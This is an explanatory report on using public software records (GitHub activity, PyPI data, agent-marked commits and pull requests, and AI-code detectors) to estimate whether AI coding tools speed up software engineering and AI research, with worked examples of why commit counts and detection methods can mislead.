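# Detecting AI speedup in software and AI research from public code and package data

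## What public software records are, and what "uplift" means

Public software records are the time-stamped traces that programmers leave when they work publicly. Most are on code hosts, package registries and app stores. A code host, such as GitHub, stores programs' code and the history of who changed what. A package registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, is a public catalogue from which programmers install ready-made components. App stores list finished programs for phones and browsers. Anyone can read much of this material, and it covers the years before and after AI coding tools appeared.

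Researchers hope to use public software records to tell whether AI is making software engineering faster, and perhaps whether it is speeding up the research that produces new AI systems. Counting alone can't answer either question. The easiest way to see why is to follow one small change from the programmer who writes it to someone who benefits from it.

### From an edited line to a user

Suppose a Python package that reads dates from text files misreads the year "31" as 1931 instead of 2031. A user reports the fault on the package's GitHub page by opening what programmers call an issue. This creates the first public record, because GitHub publishes an entry for each such event, giving the account that acted, the project and the time.

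Mara, a volunteer, edits four lines of the code on her laptop. This leaves no public trace, so outsiders can't see whether it took her ten minutes or two hours. When the fix works, she bundles the edits into a commit, a recorded set of changes with a short description. She keeps it on a branch, a separate line of the project's history where she can work without affecting anyone else's work. The commit becomes public when she pushes it, or uploads it, to GitHub, which logs the push and the identifiers of the branch's latest commit before and after.

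Mara then opens a pull request (PR), a proposal to merge her changes into the project. She doesn't have permission to change the project's repository (the store of its code and history), so she works from a fork, her own copy of it. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, open-source projects favour forks, while small teams on private projects more often share one repository. Automated tests run on the change. A maintainer, one of the people who look after the package, reviews it, asks for another test in a comment, then approves and merges it. The opening, review, comment and merge each leave an entry. The maintainer also closes the issue, and the time from report to fix is the bug-fix latency.

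People who install the package in the ordinary way still don't have the merged fix. Maintainers usually gather several merged changes and publish them together as a release, a numbered version for others to use. A release is based on a tag, which marks one point in the project's history, and GitHub's *About releases* notes that the tag and the release can have different dates. To put the new version on PyPI, the maintainer sets the version number, builds the installable files and uploads them, as the Python Packaging User Guide's *The Packaging Flow* explains. PyPI's *BigQuery Datasets* describes two public tables, one for package details and one for downloads, and the upload adds an entry to the first.

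When the user who reported the fault installs the new version, the download table gains a row with the time, the package, the version and the program that fetched it. That row is the nearest thing to a trace of a user, but it is a poor one. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls download counts highly inaccurate because copies already saved on a machine lower them, mirror sites can raise or lower them, and some people run scripts to inflate them. A package can also be popular without being good, and the table doesn't record whether the new version fixed the dates.

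So the public record doesn't include the effort of making software or the benefit of using it. This is a problem because a claim that AI has made someone more productive is a claim about effort and benefit.

### The AI tools and where they enter

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sorts AI coding tools into autocomplete, agents that a person supervises, and agents that work alone. Autocomplete came first, with GitHub Copilot in June 2022. Autocomplete tools suggest the next lines as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. Such a tool might have supplied two of Mara's four lines, and she would have done everything after that as before.

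Coding agents also edit files and run code, and they can propose changes themselves. With a supervised agent, Mara would describe the fault in a sentence or two and watch while the agent found the right file, edited it, ran the tests and tried again if they failed. She would approve the result and take responsibility for it. These tools spread from early 2025. One is Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Overview* describes it as a tool that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands.

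An agent that works alone takes on the whole task. Mara assigns it the issue, as she would to a colleague, and leaves it to work. GitHub launched such an agent in May 2025. It runs on remote machines, where, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it can study the repository, draw up a plan, change code on a branch and, if asked, open a pull request. GitHub contrasts it with the "agent mode" in a programmer's editor, where the person and the agent work at the same time. The boundary has blurred in practice, since Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way. Demirer and colleagues observe that the two ways of working differ mostly in the size of the task and how closely anyone is watching.

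The difference matters for reading the records because the tools help at different stages. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, autocomplete only helps write lines. A supervised agent writes lines and whole files, and helps the person assemble commits and pull requests faster. An agent working alone can also produce the commits and pull requests, though somebody normally has to review them. None of these tools helps put out a release in this scheme, so one would expect AI to show up most strongly in the early traces, even if releases did not change.

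### What uplift is

Uplift is the extra output people produce because they used AI, compared with what the same people would have produced without it. Mara's week with an agent is at least partly on record, but the same week without one never happened, so there is no record of it to compare against.

Comparing a developer's output before and after she took up an AI agent doesn't reliably show how much the agent helped. She may have taken it up because she had a large project ahead of her, or because she had just left a job and had free time, and in either case her output would have risen anyway. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that when AI use and better performance appear together in an organisation, the cause may be that keener staff took up AI first, or that the organisation changed other things at the same time.

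According to the same guidelines, people use the word "uplift" inconsistently. The UK AI Safety Institute has used it for the help that AI might give to people planning harm, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. The word also suggests a gain, but a tool can have no effect or a harmful one, so uplift as used here can be zero or negative.

It is also hard to decide what to count as output. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day, writing four documents and four pull requests that each take an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document, and she now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. How much more productive she is depends on how the documents and pull requests are counted.

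Her uplift is 33% if we measure it on her old workload, which used to take eight hours and now takes six (8/6 ≈ 1.33). It is 50% if we measure it on her new workload, which would have taken twelve hours at her old speeds and now takes eight. But her employer presumably cares about the value of her work, which depends on how well pull requests can substitute for documents. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, a gain of about 41%. An outsider who could see only her pull requests would report a gain of 100%.

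The gap between these measures widens as AI gets better at one task and not at others. In METR's more extreme example, the time needed for a pull request falls from five hours to one. The uplift is then 67% on the old workload, 200% on the new one and 124% in value, while the developer produces five times as many pull requests. METR shows that the gain in value lies between the other two uplift figures if people divide their time to get the most value and judge correctly how much AI helps with each task. Real people may do neither. For example, they may take on what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which they do only because AI has made them quick. A public record would show such a task in full, but not that it was done only because of AI.

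### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who argue that AI has sped up software may mean that there are more lines of code, commits and pull requests, or that programmers release more software. They may instead mean that there is more *useful* software, which people rely on and which does something they needed. Or they may mean that AI research is moving faster. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

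A rise in commits can greatly overstate uplift, as in this invented example. Three people at a university maintain a program that feeds training data into AI experiments. In March they work without AI agents and make 20 commits. In September they use agents for nearly everything and make 60. Twenty of those do the same work as in March. Another 25 exist only because the agent commits after every small step, where a person would have committed once at the end. The remaining 15 build a dashboard nobody had asked for, which shows how long the tests take.

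The team still publishes one release a month, because one member checks each release by hand and has one afternoon a month to do it. The release contains the same fixes it would have contained anyway, so the program's 400 users are no better off. A research group uses the program to run ten experiments a month. The group wants to run more, but it has to wait its turn for the university's computers.

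| Claim | What one would count | March | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| More activity | Commits | 20 | 60 |
| More released software | Releases | 1 | 1 |
| More useful software | People served, with the same fixes | 400 | 400 |
| Faster AI research | Experiments completed | 10 | 10 |

The bottom row has the highest stakes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) breaks AI research and development (R&D) into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI R&D automation is the use of AI to carry out parts of that process, from asking a chatbot for hypotheses to running teams of artificial researchers. Writing code is a large part of the work, but not all of it. AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much more code their staff merge, and Kwa (2026), writing at METR, uses one of these figures to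 estimate how much more each researcher gets done. He distinguishes this from the pace of a company's R&D as a whole, which also depends on its computing power.

The invented team's public record shows activity without benefit, but public records can also miss real uplift. If an agent lets Mara fix the date fault in ten minutes instead of two hours, and she uses the time she saved for a client's private work, GitHub shows one small commit, just as it would have without AI.

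### Why outsiders use public records anyway

Despite these problems, people start from public traces mostly because they can't get the better evidence. The AI companies know how their researchers spend their hours, which decisions they leave to AI and how they divide up their computers. Chan and colleagues would like companies to track all of this, but they accept that some of it is commercially sensitive and may have to go only to auditors or governments. They suggest that outsiders begin by estimating researcher headcount and computer use from public sources, neither of which involves examining the software itself.

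Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI systems, are public and easy to repeat. They measure what a system can do on those tasks, but not how often people use it or how much of that ability carries over to real work, where goals are vague, projects run long and colleagues have to agree.

Surveys are easy to run and can cover things that no log contains. But to answer a question such as "how long would last month's work have taken you without AI?", respondents must imagine a month that did not occur. METR (2026), which ran such a survey, also suspects that people who try to report the value of their work often report its speed instead. The two measures differ whenever AI changes which tasks people choose.

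In principle, the best remedy is a randomised trial, which supplies the missing comparison directly by choosing at random who may use AI, or on which tasks. But trials are expensive and have become harder to run well. METR (2026) reports that some developers and tasks never enter its experiments with programmers, and that the speedup could be much higher for these than for the ones that do.

Public records are what METR calls observational evidence. Such evidence is plentiful, fairly cheap to collect, and covers a broad range of tasks, but it is prone to selection effects because people choose for themselves whether to use AI. Public records also have an advantage over surveys, because Mara's 2021 commit still has its original date and does not depend on her memory.

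A trace is evidence of uplift if it is more likely to appear with uplift than without it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that commits would triple if AI were producing real uplift, and a 60% chance that they would triple if programmers had merely let agents commit more often. Seeing commits triple should then multiply the analyst's odds in favour of uplift by 90/60, or 1.5. If another trace had a 60% chance of appearing with uplift and a 10% chance without it, seeing it would multiply the odds by six, making it stronger evidence even though it is less likely to appear.

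## Collecting activity counts that can be compared over time

The largest public totals of software activity come from the Octoverse, GitHub's annual statistical report. *Octoverse* (2026) covers the twelve months to 30 September 2026. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that year's totals as 34.3 billion commits, 17.9 billion pushes and 1.3 billion merged pull requests. The previous edition, *Octoverse* (2025), gave 986 million commits. Most of the 35-fold difference between the two commit totals comes from a change in what GitHub counted.

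GitHub's monthly figures are as easy to misread. Campbell (2026), in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*, reported 1.4 billion commits a month in April and 2.9 billion in August. Smith (2026), in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*, gave 7.38 billion for September. If these figures all count the same thing, commits about doubled in four months and then grew to about 2.5 times that level in the next month. An analyst has to find out whether the figures count the same thing before asking if AI made anyone faster.

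### Where the counts come from

Outsiders can use GitHub's published totals, request data from its servers, or use one of two independent collections, GH Archive and World of Code. These sources can count the same work differently. Suppose Mara, the volunteer who fixed the date fault, sets an agent to work on a side branch of her fork. The agent makes eight commits and pushes three times. The maintainer combines the eight commits into one when merging them, which programmers call squashing, and a week later Mara deletes her fork. Depending on the source, her work may appear as three pushes, one commit or nine commits.

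GitHub compiles the Octoverse from its own records, so it is the only one of these sources that can cover everyone's private projects. GitHub reported that 81.5% of contributions in 2025, which include pushes, issues, pull requests, comments and reviews, were made in private repositories. The 2025 edition covers public activity unless otherwise noted and excludes the bots GitHub can recognise, while the 2026 totals generally cover both public and private projects. Nobody outside the company can repeat either count, and the method published in 2025 doesn't specify how GitHub treats forks or deleted work.

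GitHub's programming interfaces (APIs) let a program request the history of a particular project or developer as it exists on the day of the request. A request for the package's main branch would return one commit for Mara's work, because the maintainer squashed her eight commits into one. GitHub keeps the original eight with the pull request even after she deletes the fork, but an analyst would have to look for them there. Demirer and colleagues used the APIs to collect commit histories from the main branches of public repositories, so their data omit side branches and anything users had deleted by then. Work from 2021 has had about five years longer to be deleted than work from last month, so histories downloaded on a single day can make recent activity look too high compared with earlier activity. GitHub also limits how many requests an account can make, so the APIs are better for following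 a chosen group than for counting activity across the whole site.

GH Archive saves GitHub's public feed of events as they happen, so it would keep Mara's three pushes even after she deleted the fork. Her eight commits couldn't be counted directly, because the entries for pushes don't list them all. Demirer and colleagues also found missing dates and incomplete coverage of commits, especially after mid-2024, and concluded that GH Archive was good for finding active developers but not for measuring how much they did. To someone who overlooked these gaps, commits could appear to fall just as coding agents were spreading, which is the opposite of the error that deleted work causes.

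World of Code is an academic collection of public repositories copied from GitHub and other hosts. Git, the software that tracks changes in these repositories, calculates each commit's identifier from its contents. A commit has the same identifier in a thousand forks, so World of Code can store it once. If World of Code had copied Mara's fork in time, it would hold her eight commits and the maintainer's combined one. New versions of the collection come out some time apart, so it is better for checking a past year than for following the current month.

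| Source | Private projects | Forks | Deleted work | Side branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octoverse | Mostly excluded in 2025, mostly included in 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Pushes to them probably count |
| GitHub's APIs | Only with permission | Separate repositories, which the analyst can include or skip | Mostly missing | Available on request |
| GH Archive | Excluded | Pushes to public forks count | Events stay on record | Pushes to them count |
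| World of Code | Excluded | Shared commits count once | Kept if copied earlier | Included if they existed at copying |

### Checking September 2026 against 2025

One way to test a count is to use its reported growth to calculate an earlier count, then compare that with a figure published at the time. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* describes the 7.4 billion commits in September 2026 as a sixfold rise in a year, while Smith reports a more than fivefold rise. These growth rates imply between 1.2 and 1.5 billion commits in September 2025. But GitHub's 2025 report gave a record of nearly 100 million for August 2025. Commits did not rise twelvefold in one month, so the two figures can't be measuring the same thing.

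Some of the gap comes from reporting pushes as commits. The 2025 report gives an average of 82.19 million pushes a month, which makes 986.3 million a year, the same number it elsewhere gives for commits. A companion post, GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025*, has "code pushes" in its title and "986 million commits" in its text. The "nearly 100 million commits" of August 2025 were therefore almost certainly pushes. One push can contain several commits. In GitHub's *Committing like Crazy* (2010), a single day's 33,154 pushes contained 109,290 commits, or 3.3 per push. The 2026 totals work out to 1.9 commits per push.

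The gap is still large when only pushes are compared. Smith gives 0.69 billion pushes for September 2025, about seven times the August figure. Private projects could account for most of the difference. If only 18.5% of pushes were public, the same share as for contributions in general, 100 million public pushes would mean about 540 million in total.

That is still 150 million short, and another comparison suggests that private projects aren't the whole explanation. The 2025 report's public and private contributions add up to 6.09 billion, or about 508 million a month if both cover a full year. That total includes comments, issues and reviews as well as pushes, but it is still lower than the 690 million pushes in the newer count. Bots may account for the rest. GitHub tried to remove them from the 2025 report, but engineers planning storage would want to include them because bots' pushes also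 take up space.

EconoTimes reports that GitHub recalculated its 2024 and 2025 push counts with matching definitions before comparing them with 2026, which in effect confirms that the old and new counts don't match. It is still unclear how much of the difference comes from private projects and how much from bots or something else, partly because the 2025 report is inconsistent about its scope. The report's monthly figures for pushes (82.2 million), new pull requests (47.5 million) and new issues (17.5 million) add up to 147 million. It counts all three as contributions, but reports only about 94 million public contributions a month. At least one of the three figures therefore probably includes private work, even though the report is supposed to cover public activity by default.

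An outsider could narrow this down with GitHub's Innovation Graph, a regularly updated dataset of public activity in each economy, by adding up the pushes for the third quarter of 2025. A total of roughly 250 to 300 million would suggest that the 2025 report counted only public pushes. The total would be slightly low because GitHub withholds an economy's figure when fewer than 100 developers were active there.

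GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, also seems to have mixed up the counts. In April 2026 he wrote that there had been 1 billion commits in 2025 and that there were now 275 million a week, on pace for 14 billion in the year. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quoted the comparison, which implies a 14-fold rise. But the 1 billion looks like the 986 million pushes from the 2025 report, and on the newer count, September 2025 alone had more commits than that.

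### How commits could rise 2.5 times in a month

The rise from 2.9 billion to 7.4 billion is suspicious, partly because Campbell's article appeared on 20 August, so its August figure can't cover the whole month. That figure may cover the latest thirty days, or it may be a full-month projection from part of a month. Either way, the growth to September's figure probably took longer than a month.

The monthly figures also don't add up to the annual total. Even if every month from October 2025 to April 2026 had as many commits as April, and every month from May to August had as many as August, those eleven months would total 7 × 1.4 + 4 × 2.9 = 21.4 billion. Adding September's 7.4 billion makes 28.8 billion, 5.5 billion less than the 34.3 billion that GitHub reported for the year. Raising all of August to September's level would bring the total to only 33.3 billion. Unless commits peaked earlier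 in the year and then fell, the April and August figures must come from a narrower count than the September one.

April's figure of 1.4 billion also looks too low because it falls within the 1.2 to 1.5 billion range implied for September 2025, which would mean commits were roughly flat for seven months. But public activity grew during part of that time. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* reports that pushes and pull requests from one economy to public repositories in another rose 16% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. A change in counting probably explains much of the September jump, though GitHub's published figures don't show how much.

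Some of the jump may still be real activity. *Building Git infrastructure for agent-scale development* (Celenza, 2026), written by a GitHub engineer, describes agents that commit or save a checkpoint after nearly every action. If the maker of a popular agent changed its default from one commit per task to one per step, GitHub's total could rise sharply within weeks while the finished code stayed the same. But splitting each push into smaller commits can't fully explain the jump, because there were about two commits per push in both September 2025 and September 2026. If agents are behind the rise, they must also be pushing more often.

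GitHub's own capacity is another possible cause. Campbell reports that the company blamed a seven-hour outage in August on capacity failures. Smith explains that GitHub keeps five full copies of each repository by default and that every copy takes part in every write, so a push is only as fast as the slowest copy. An agent that has to wait for each push to finish will make fewer pushes when the servers are slow, so extra capacity can raise the count even if neither the agents nor what people ask of them changes. Tom's Hardware reports that GitHub added 4 million processor cores, 160 petabytes of storage and 50 terabits per second of network capacity in 2026.

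The record of incidents loosely fits this explanation. *GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) lists two incidents of degraded performance in September, and the next report lists eight in October. Agents may have been able to catch up in September, in which case October's count could dip for reasons unrelated to how useful they are. Incident counts are a crude guide, since they don't show how long each incident lasted or whether it affected pushes.

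A few very busy projects could also change the total. According to Smith, GitHub's busiest repository handled about a billion requests in August. Most of those were presumably reads rather than commits, but they show how much traffic one automated project can generate. Someone with data on individual repositories could check whether the jump remains after removing the busiest thousand.

Programming may also have increased sharply. GitHub said activity picked up around June as models improved, agent tools spread and more agents ran on remote machines, though EconoTimes notes that it did not attribute the increase to any one of these. Even so, a rise this large in a single month would be surprising, and the underlying figures are too doubtful to use as a growth rate. Comparing September 2026 with September 2025 is safer because GitHub's engineers published the figures for both months together.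 Between those months, commits rose five- or sixfold and pushes rose 4.9-fold.

### Merged pull requests

The number of merged pull requests depends less on how often an agent commits, since Mara's eight commits produce only one merged pull request. GitHub's total rose about 2.5 times, from 518.7 million in the 2025 report to 1.3 billion in the 2026 report. This comparison could have the same problem as the comparison of pushes, because the 2025 report presents its total alongside figures for public repositories.

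The same check shows closer agreement for pull requests. Willison describes a GitHub chart showing 220 million merged pull requests a month, alongside 7.38 billion commits for September. Smith says the pull request count rose nearly fourfold over the year, so it must have been a little over 55 million in September 2025. The 2025 report gives a monthly average of 43.2 million and annual growth of 29%, which would put the rate near 49 million by the end of that year. These two estimates differ by roughly an eighth, whereas the old and new counts of pushes differ sevenfold. GitHub's older total for pull requests probably already included private projects.

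The two reports still cover different twelve-month windows. The 2025 report runs from September to August and the 2026 report from October to September, so the newer one includes a record month. Replacing September 2026 with September 2025 lowers the total from 1.3 billion to about 1.14 billion, and the rise from 2.5-fold to about 2.2-fold. This is much less than the fourfold rise from one September to the next, because the growth came late in the year.

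The 35-fold rise in commits can be recalculated in the same way. If no month in the year to September 2025 had more commits than that September, the year's total was at most 15 to 18 billion. The following year's 34.3 billion is about twice that or somewhat more. If commits had previously been growing by about 25% a year, as GitHub reported for pushes, the rise would be between twofold and threefold.

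Even a consistent count of merged pull requests measures only activity. An agent can split one task into several requests, and more than 40% of pull requests opened in September 2026 began as an agent's draft. There were about 34 commits per merged pull request that month, up from between 22 and 27 a year earlier. Programmers and agents may be committing in smaller steps, or more of their work may never get merged.

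### A procedure for collecting counts

An analyst who wants a series that will hold up for several years can avoid most of these problems with four habits.

1. **Fix the definition.** Write down whether the count is of pushes or commits, which branches it covers, and whether it includes bots and squashed work. If the definition has to change, recalculate the earlier years or publish both versions. GitHub did this in 2025 for the minutes that its automated tests and builds ran. It reported 11.5 billion under a new definition and 13.5 billion under the previous year's.

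2. **Fix the population.** Choose the projects or developers by a rule that doesn't depend on what happened later, such as every public repository with a commit in at least ten months of 2021. Site-wide totals rise whenever people join, and more than 36 million did so in the year to August 2025. A fixed group has the opposite problem, because old projects go quiet. It helps to draw a new group by the same rule each year and compare the groups at the same age.

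3. **Keep dated snapshots.** Save the raw data and the web page it came from, with the date of each. Most deleted work disappears from the APIs, and publishers revise their figures. GitHub corrected its 2025 report after publication, raising the number of repositories that use Dependabot, its tool for proposing component updates, from 846,000 to 2.66 million. The first figure had left out projects that switched the tool on in their settings. Someone who noted the old figure one year and the new one the next would have recorded a tripling that never happened.

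4. **Check against a second source.** For a few hundred repositories, count the same month's commits through the APIs and in World of Code, and repeat this for several years. The two needn't agree exactly, but if the ratio between them changes, one of the sources has probably changed. For site-wide totals, where no outsider can recount, check at least that the months add up to the year and that each growth rate agrees with the figure published for the earlier date.

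## Identifying which work was done by AI

Even a consistent count of commits doesn't show how many of them AI wrote. Suppose Mara has an agent write her next fix. The commit could appear on GitHub under the agent's name, under hers with a line crediting the agent, or under hers alone. That depends on the agent, how she has set it up, and whether she or the agent makes the commit.

Outsiders can most easily find AI-marked work, meaning commits and pull requests with a visible sign of AI use. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) identifies four kinds of sign in World of Code, which covers more than 180 million repositories.

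### Four kinds of sign

Some agents have their own accounts. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, commits under its own name and email address, so Khosravani and Mockus searched for that exact address in World of Code's index of authors.

Other agents put a signature in the commit message. Replit, an online service for building apps, adds lines such as "Generated by Replit", and Claude Code by default adds a line crediting Claude as co-author. Khosravani and Mockus used text patterns to search for these signatures in the collection's commit messages.

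Aider, a command-line tool, adds "(aider)" to the end of the developer's name. Its commits don't come from a single account, so finding them requires scanning author names for that ending. A scan of the December 2024 edition of World of Code found 355 developers and 25,215 commits, although only four projects had an Aider configuration file.

Sometimes a configuration file is the only sign of AI use. A file named CLAUDE.md, for example, holds instructions that Claude Code reads when it starts work on a project, and .cursorrules does the same for Cursor, an AI code editor. A search for file names found Cursor in 28,909 projects, while a search of commits found no trace of it. But a file shows only that someone prepared the project for an agent. Of the 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file in the April 2026 edition, 64% also had a commit with Claude's mark. People in the other projects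 may have tried Claude and given up, or may use it every day without leaving marks.

### A thirtyfold gap

The count depends heavily on which signs researchers look for. In the October 2025 edition, Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 Claude Code commits by searching for its account. Searching commit messages as well raised the total to 850,157, about 30 times as many. That moved Claude Code from well down the list of agents to second place, behind GitHub Copilot's agent, which had 1,127,201 commits.

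They then checked by hand how many matches were genuine. For most combinations of sign and edition, they drew a random sample, read each commit with its message and project, and labelled the match genuine, false or uncertain. They report 495 labels, but the sample sizes they list add up to 485.

| Sign | Genuine matches, October 2025 | Genuine matches, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | 100% of 92 | 100% of 92 |
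| Signature in the message | 75% of 80 | 90.5% of 95 |
| Tag on the author's name | 78.9% of 38 | 86.8% of 38 |
| Configuration file | Not checked | 92% of 50 |

Some of the false matches on author names came from people named Claude. The errors in the message search matter more, because that search supplies nearly all of Claude Code's total of 850,157. Khosravani and Mockus treat this total as a lower bound, which is right only if almost every match is genuine. Excluding Replit, 77.6% of the October message matches were genuine. If the same rate held for Claude Code's message matches, its total would fall to about 666,000, still 24 times the count by account. The rate pools several agents, so Claude Code's own rate could well be higher.

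Checking the commits that a search finds doesn't show which ones it missed. The first search pattern for Replit found four commits in the October edition. After Khosravani and Mockus added another line that Replit puts in its commit messages, they found 312,705.

### Estimating what both searches missed

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists can catch some, tag them and put them back. If 10% of a later catch have tags, the first catch was probably about 10% of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for two overlapping searches of the same commits.

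The account search found 28,154 Claude Code commits, and 21,971 of these (78%) also had a signature in the message. The message search found those 21,971 and another 821,824, or about 844,000 in all. If it finds 78% of Claude Code commits in general, the total is

28,154 × 843,795 / 21,971 ≈ 1.08 million,

which means that about 231,000 commits escaped both searches.

This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a commit with one sign is no more or less likely to have the other. They almost certainly aren't, because a developer can turn off Claude Code's signatures, or let it write the code and then commit by hand, and then both signs are missing. If developers made another million commits that way, the three numbers in the formula would not change, and the estimate would still be 1.08 million.

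Dependence can also make the estimate too high. There is less reason to list Claude as a commit's co-author when it is already the author. The message search may therefore catch a smaller share of those commits than of the others, in which case it misses fewer commits overall than the formula implies. At best, 1.08 million is an estimate of how many commits had some chance of carrying a sign, not of how many Claude Code helped to write.

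### How many projects use agents

Counting projects that use AI is less sensitive to missing marks than counting AI commits, because a project needs only one visible mark to be counted. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) counts projects this way in a sample of 128,018 from GitHub. Each had at least 10 stars (users' bookmarks), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and had been active shortly before the sample was drawn in August 2025. The study searches for 63 agents using 196 rules based on file names, authors, branch names and pull request labels. It covers files and commits as well as pull requests, although Khosravani and Mockus describe it as a study of pull requests.

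One of the better methods was to read each project's .gitignore, which lists files that Git should leave out of the repository. Someone who lists CLAUDE.md there probably has the file on their own machine. In 2,606 projects, such an entry was the only file-level evidence of AI use.

By February 2026, 15,467 projects had evidence of agents in their files, and another 12,951 had it only in their commits or pull requests. Together they make up 22.2% of the sample. Robbes and colleagues also give a high estimate of 28.7%, which assumes that the commit search finds 61% of agent users among projects without file evidence, as it did among projects with it. This calculation is equivalent to capture-recapture (15,467 × 22,391 / 9,440 gives the same 36,687 projects) and has the same weakness, because people who keep agent files out of a repository may also turn off signatures.

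Two people checked about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests by hand, and judged 2% of the commits and one pull request to be false matches. But the samples came from projects with evidence in both files and commits, where AI use was already likely. False matches should be more common in projects with only one kind of evidence, and those with evidence only in commits or pull requests make up nearly half of the 22.2%.

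The group has repeated its adoption estimate several times. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), a companion paper, put adoption at 15% to 19% in October 2025, and Robbes and colleagues later updated their estimate to 32% to 38% at the end of May 2026. A project that used an agent once and then stopped can still count as an adopter, so part of this rise comes from past trials adding up.

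*Agentic Very Much!* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rules to 12,794 projects created after August 2025 and found adoption of 72% to 76% in April 2026, compared with 26% to 33% in the older sample at about the same time. Some of the difference may come from the requirement that projects have 100 commits and 5,000 lines. New projects had only about seven months to reach that size, which is easier with an agent. Many of the new projects also build tools for AI agents.

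The new sample also shows signs of AI use that leaves no marks on commits. Among projects with agent files, 41% had AI marks on more than a fifth of their commits, yet 23% had no marked commits at all. Developers on some of those unmarked projects may have set up an agent and never used it, but this is unlikely to be true of all of them. In the older sample, projects about language models were especially likely to have agent files, but their share of marked commits was no higher than average. Robbes and colleagues suggest that these developers know the tools well enough to change the settings.

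### Pull requests show different agents

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) is the main public collection of pull requests made by AI agents. It contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, covering five agents up to 1 August 2025. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), which uses the data, AIDev identifies these requests by the agents' accounts, labels that the tools attach, and details of the commits.

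The best way to identify an agent's work depends on the agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), a study of Python projects from AIDev, uses branch names beginning with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/" to identify work by those agents. It identifies Devin's work by its bot account and Claude Code's by a co-author line in the text of the pull request.

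Khosravani and Mockus compared AIDev with their own search of commits:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits found in World of Code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex has by far the most pull requests in AIDev but almost no commits in the commit search, while Claude Code shows the opposite pattern. The two collections end at different dates, but the mismatch remains when they cover the same months. In those months, the commit search found 7,102 repositories using Claude Code, and AIDev contained only about a fifth of them.

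Squashing explains much of this, because the combined commit may carry no sign of the agent even when the pull request does. Robbes and colleagues therefore trace commits back to their pull requests. If a pull request shows signs of an agent, they count the whole squashed commit as AI-assisted, including any part that a person wrote.

Codex also shows how badly capture-recapture can fail when two searches cover nearly separate groups. AIDev has 84,704 Codex repositories, the commit search found 201, and only 37 were in both. The formula gives about 460,000 repositories, mostly because the overlap is so small. The overlap is more likely small because people who leave Codex marks in commits use it differently from those who have it open pull requests than because so many repositories use Codex.

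The kind of work agents seem to do also depends on whether an analyst looks at pull requests or commits. Khosravani and Mockus sorted Devin's work by the type stated in its pull request titles and commit messages. New features made up 45% of its pull requests but only 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its commits. The two samples came from different repositories, so the comparison isn't exact.

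### Detecting AI from the code itself

None of these signs catches code that a programmer accepted from autocomplete or copied from a chatbot. To find such code, researchers have to examine the code itself. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to tell AI-written from human-written Python functions (named blocks of code that each do one job).

Training the detector required examples whose origin was known. The human examples were mainly functions from 2018, before capable AI tools existed, plus some from later sets of programming exercises. To create the AI examples, one language model described each function in English and a second wrote a new function from the description. The two functions in each pair did roughly the same job, so the detector had to learn differences in style.

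On functions held back from training, the detector scored 0.964 on a measure called ROC AUC. If one picks an AI-written and a human-written function at random, there is a 96.4% chance that the detector gives the AI-written one the higher score. That is good, but even a small error rate matters when most code is human. Daniotti and colleagues therefore correct the share of functions that the detector flags:

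AI-written share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

The detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written functions it wrongly flags as AI-written, and its true-positive rate is the share of AI-written functions it correctly flags. The researchers estimate both rates from functions whose origin is known, but report an overall score instead of a single figure for either rate.

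Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written functions, wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, and flags 25% of a month's functions (these rates are invented). The corrected estimate of the AI-written share is (25 − 5) / (90 − 5), or about 24%. If programmers have since picked up habits from the AI code they read, so that the detector now wrongly flags 12% of human-written functions, the true share is about 17%, but someone still using the old 5% rate would report 24%.

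One check is to run the detector on code from before AI tools existed, where anything it flags is a false positive. Daniotti and colleagues' corrected AI share for US programmers was about zero in 2020. That supports their estimate of the false-positive rate for 2020, but doesn't show that the rate stayed the same afterwards. The true-positive rate may have changed too, because their AI examples came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, and newer models may write code differently.

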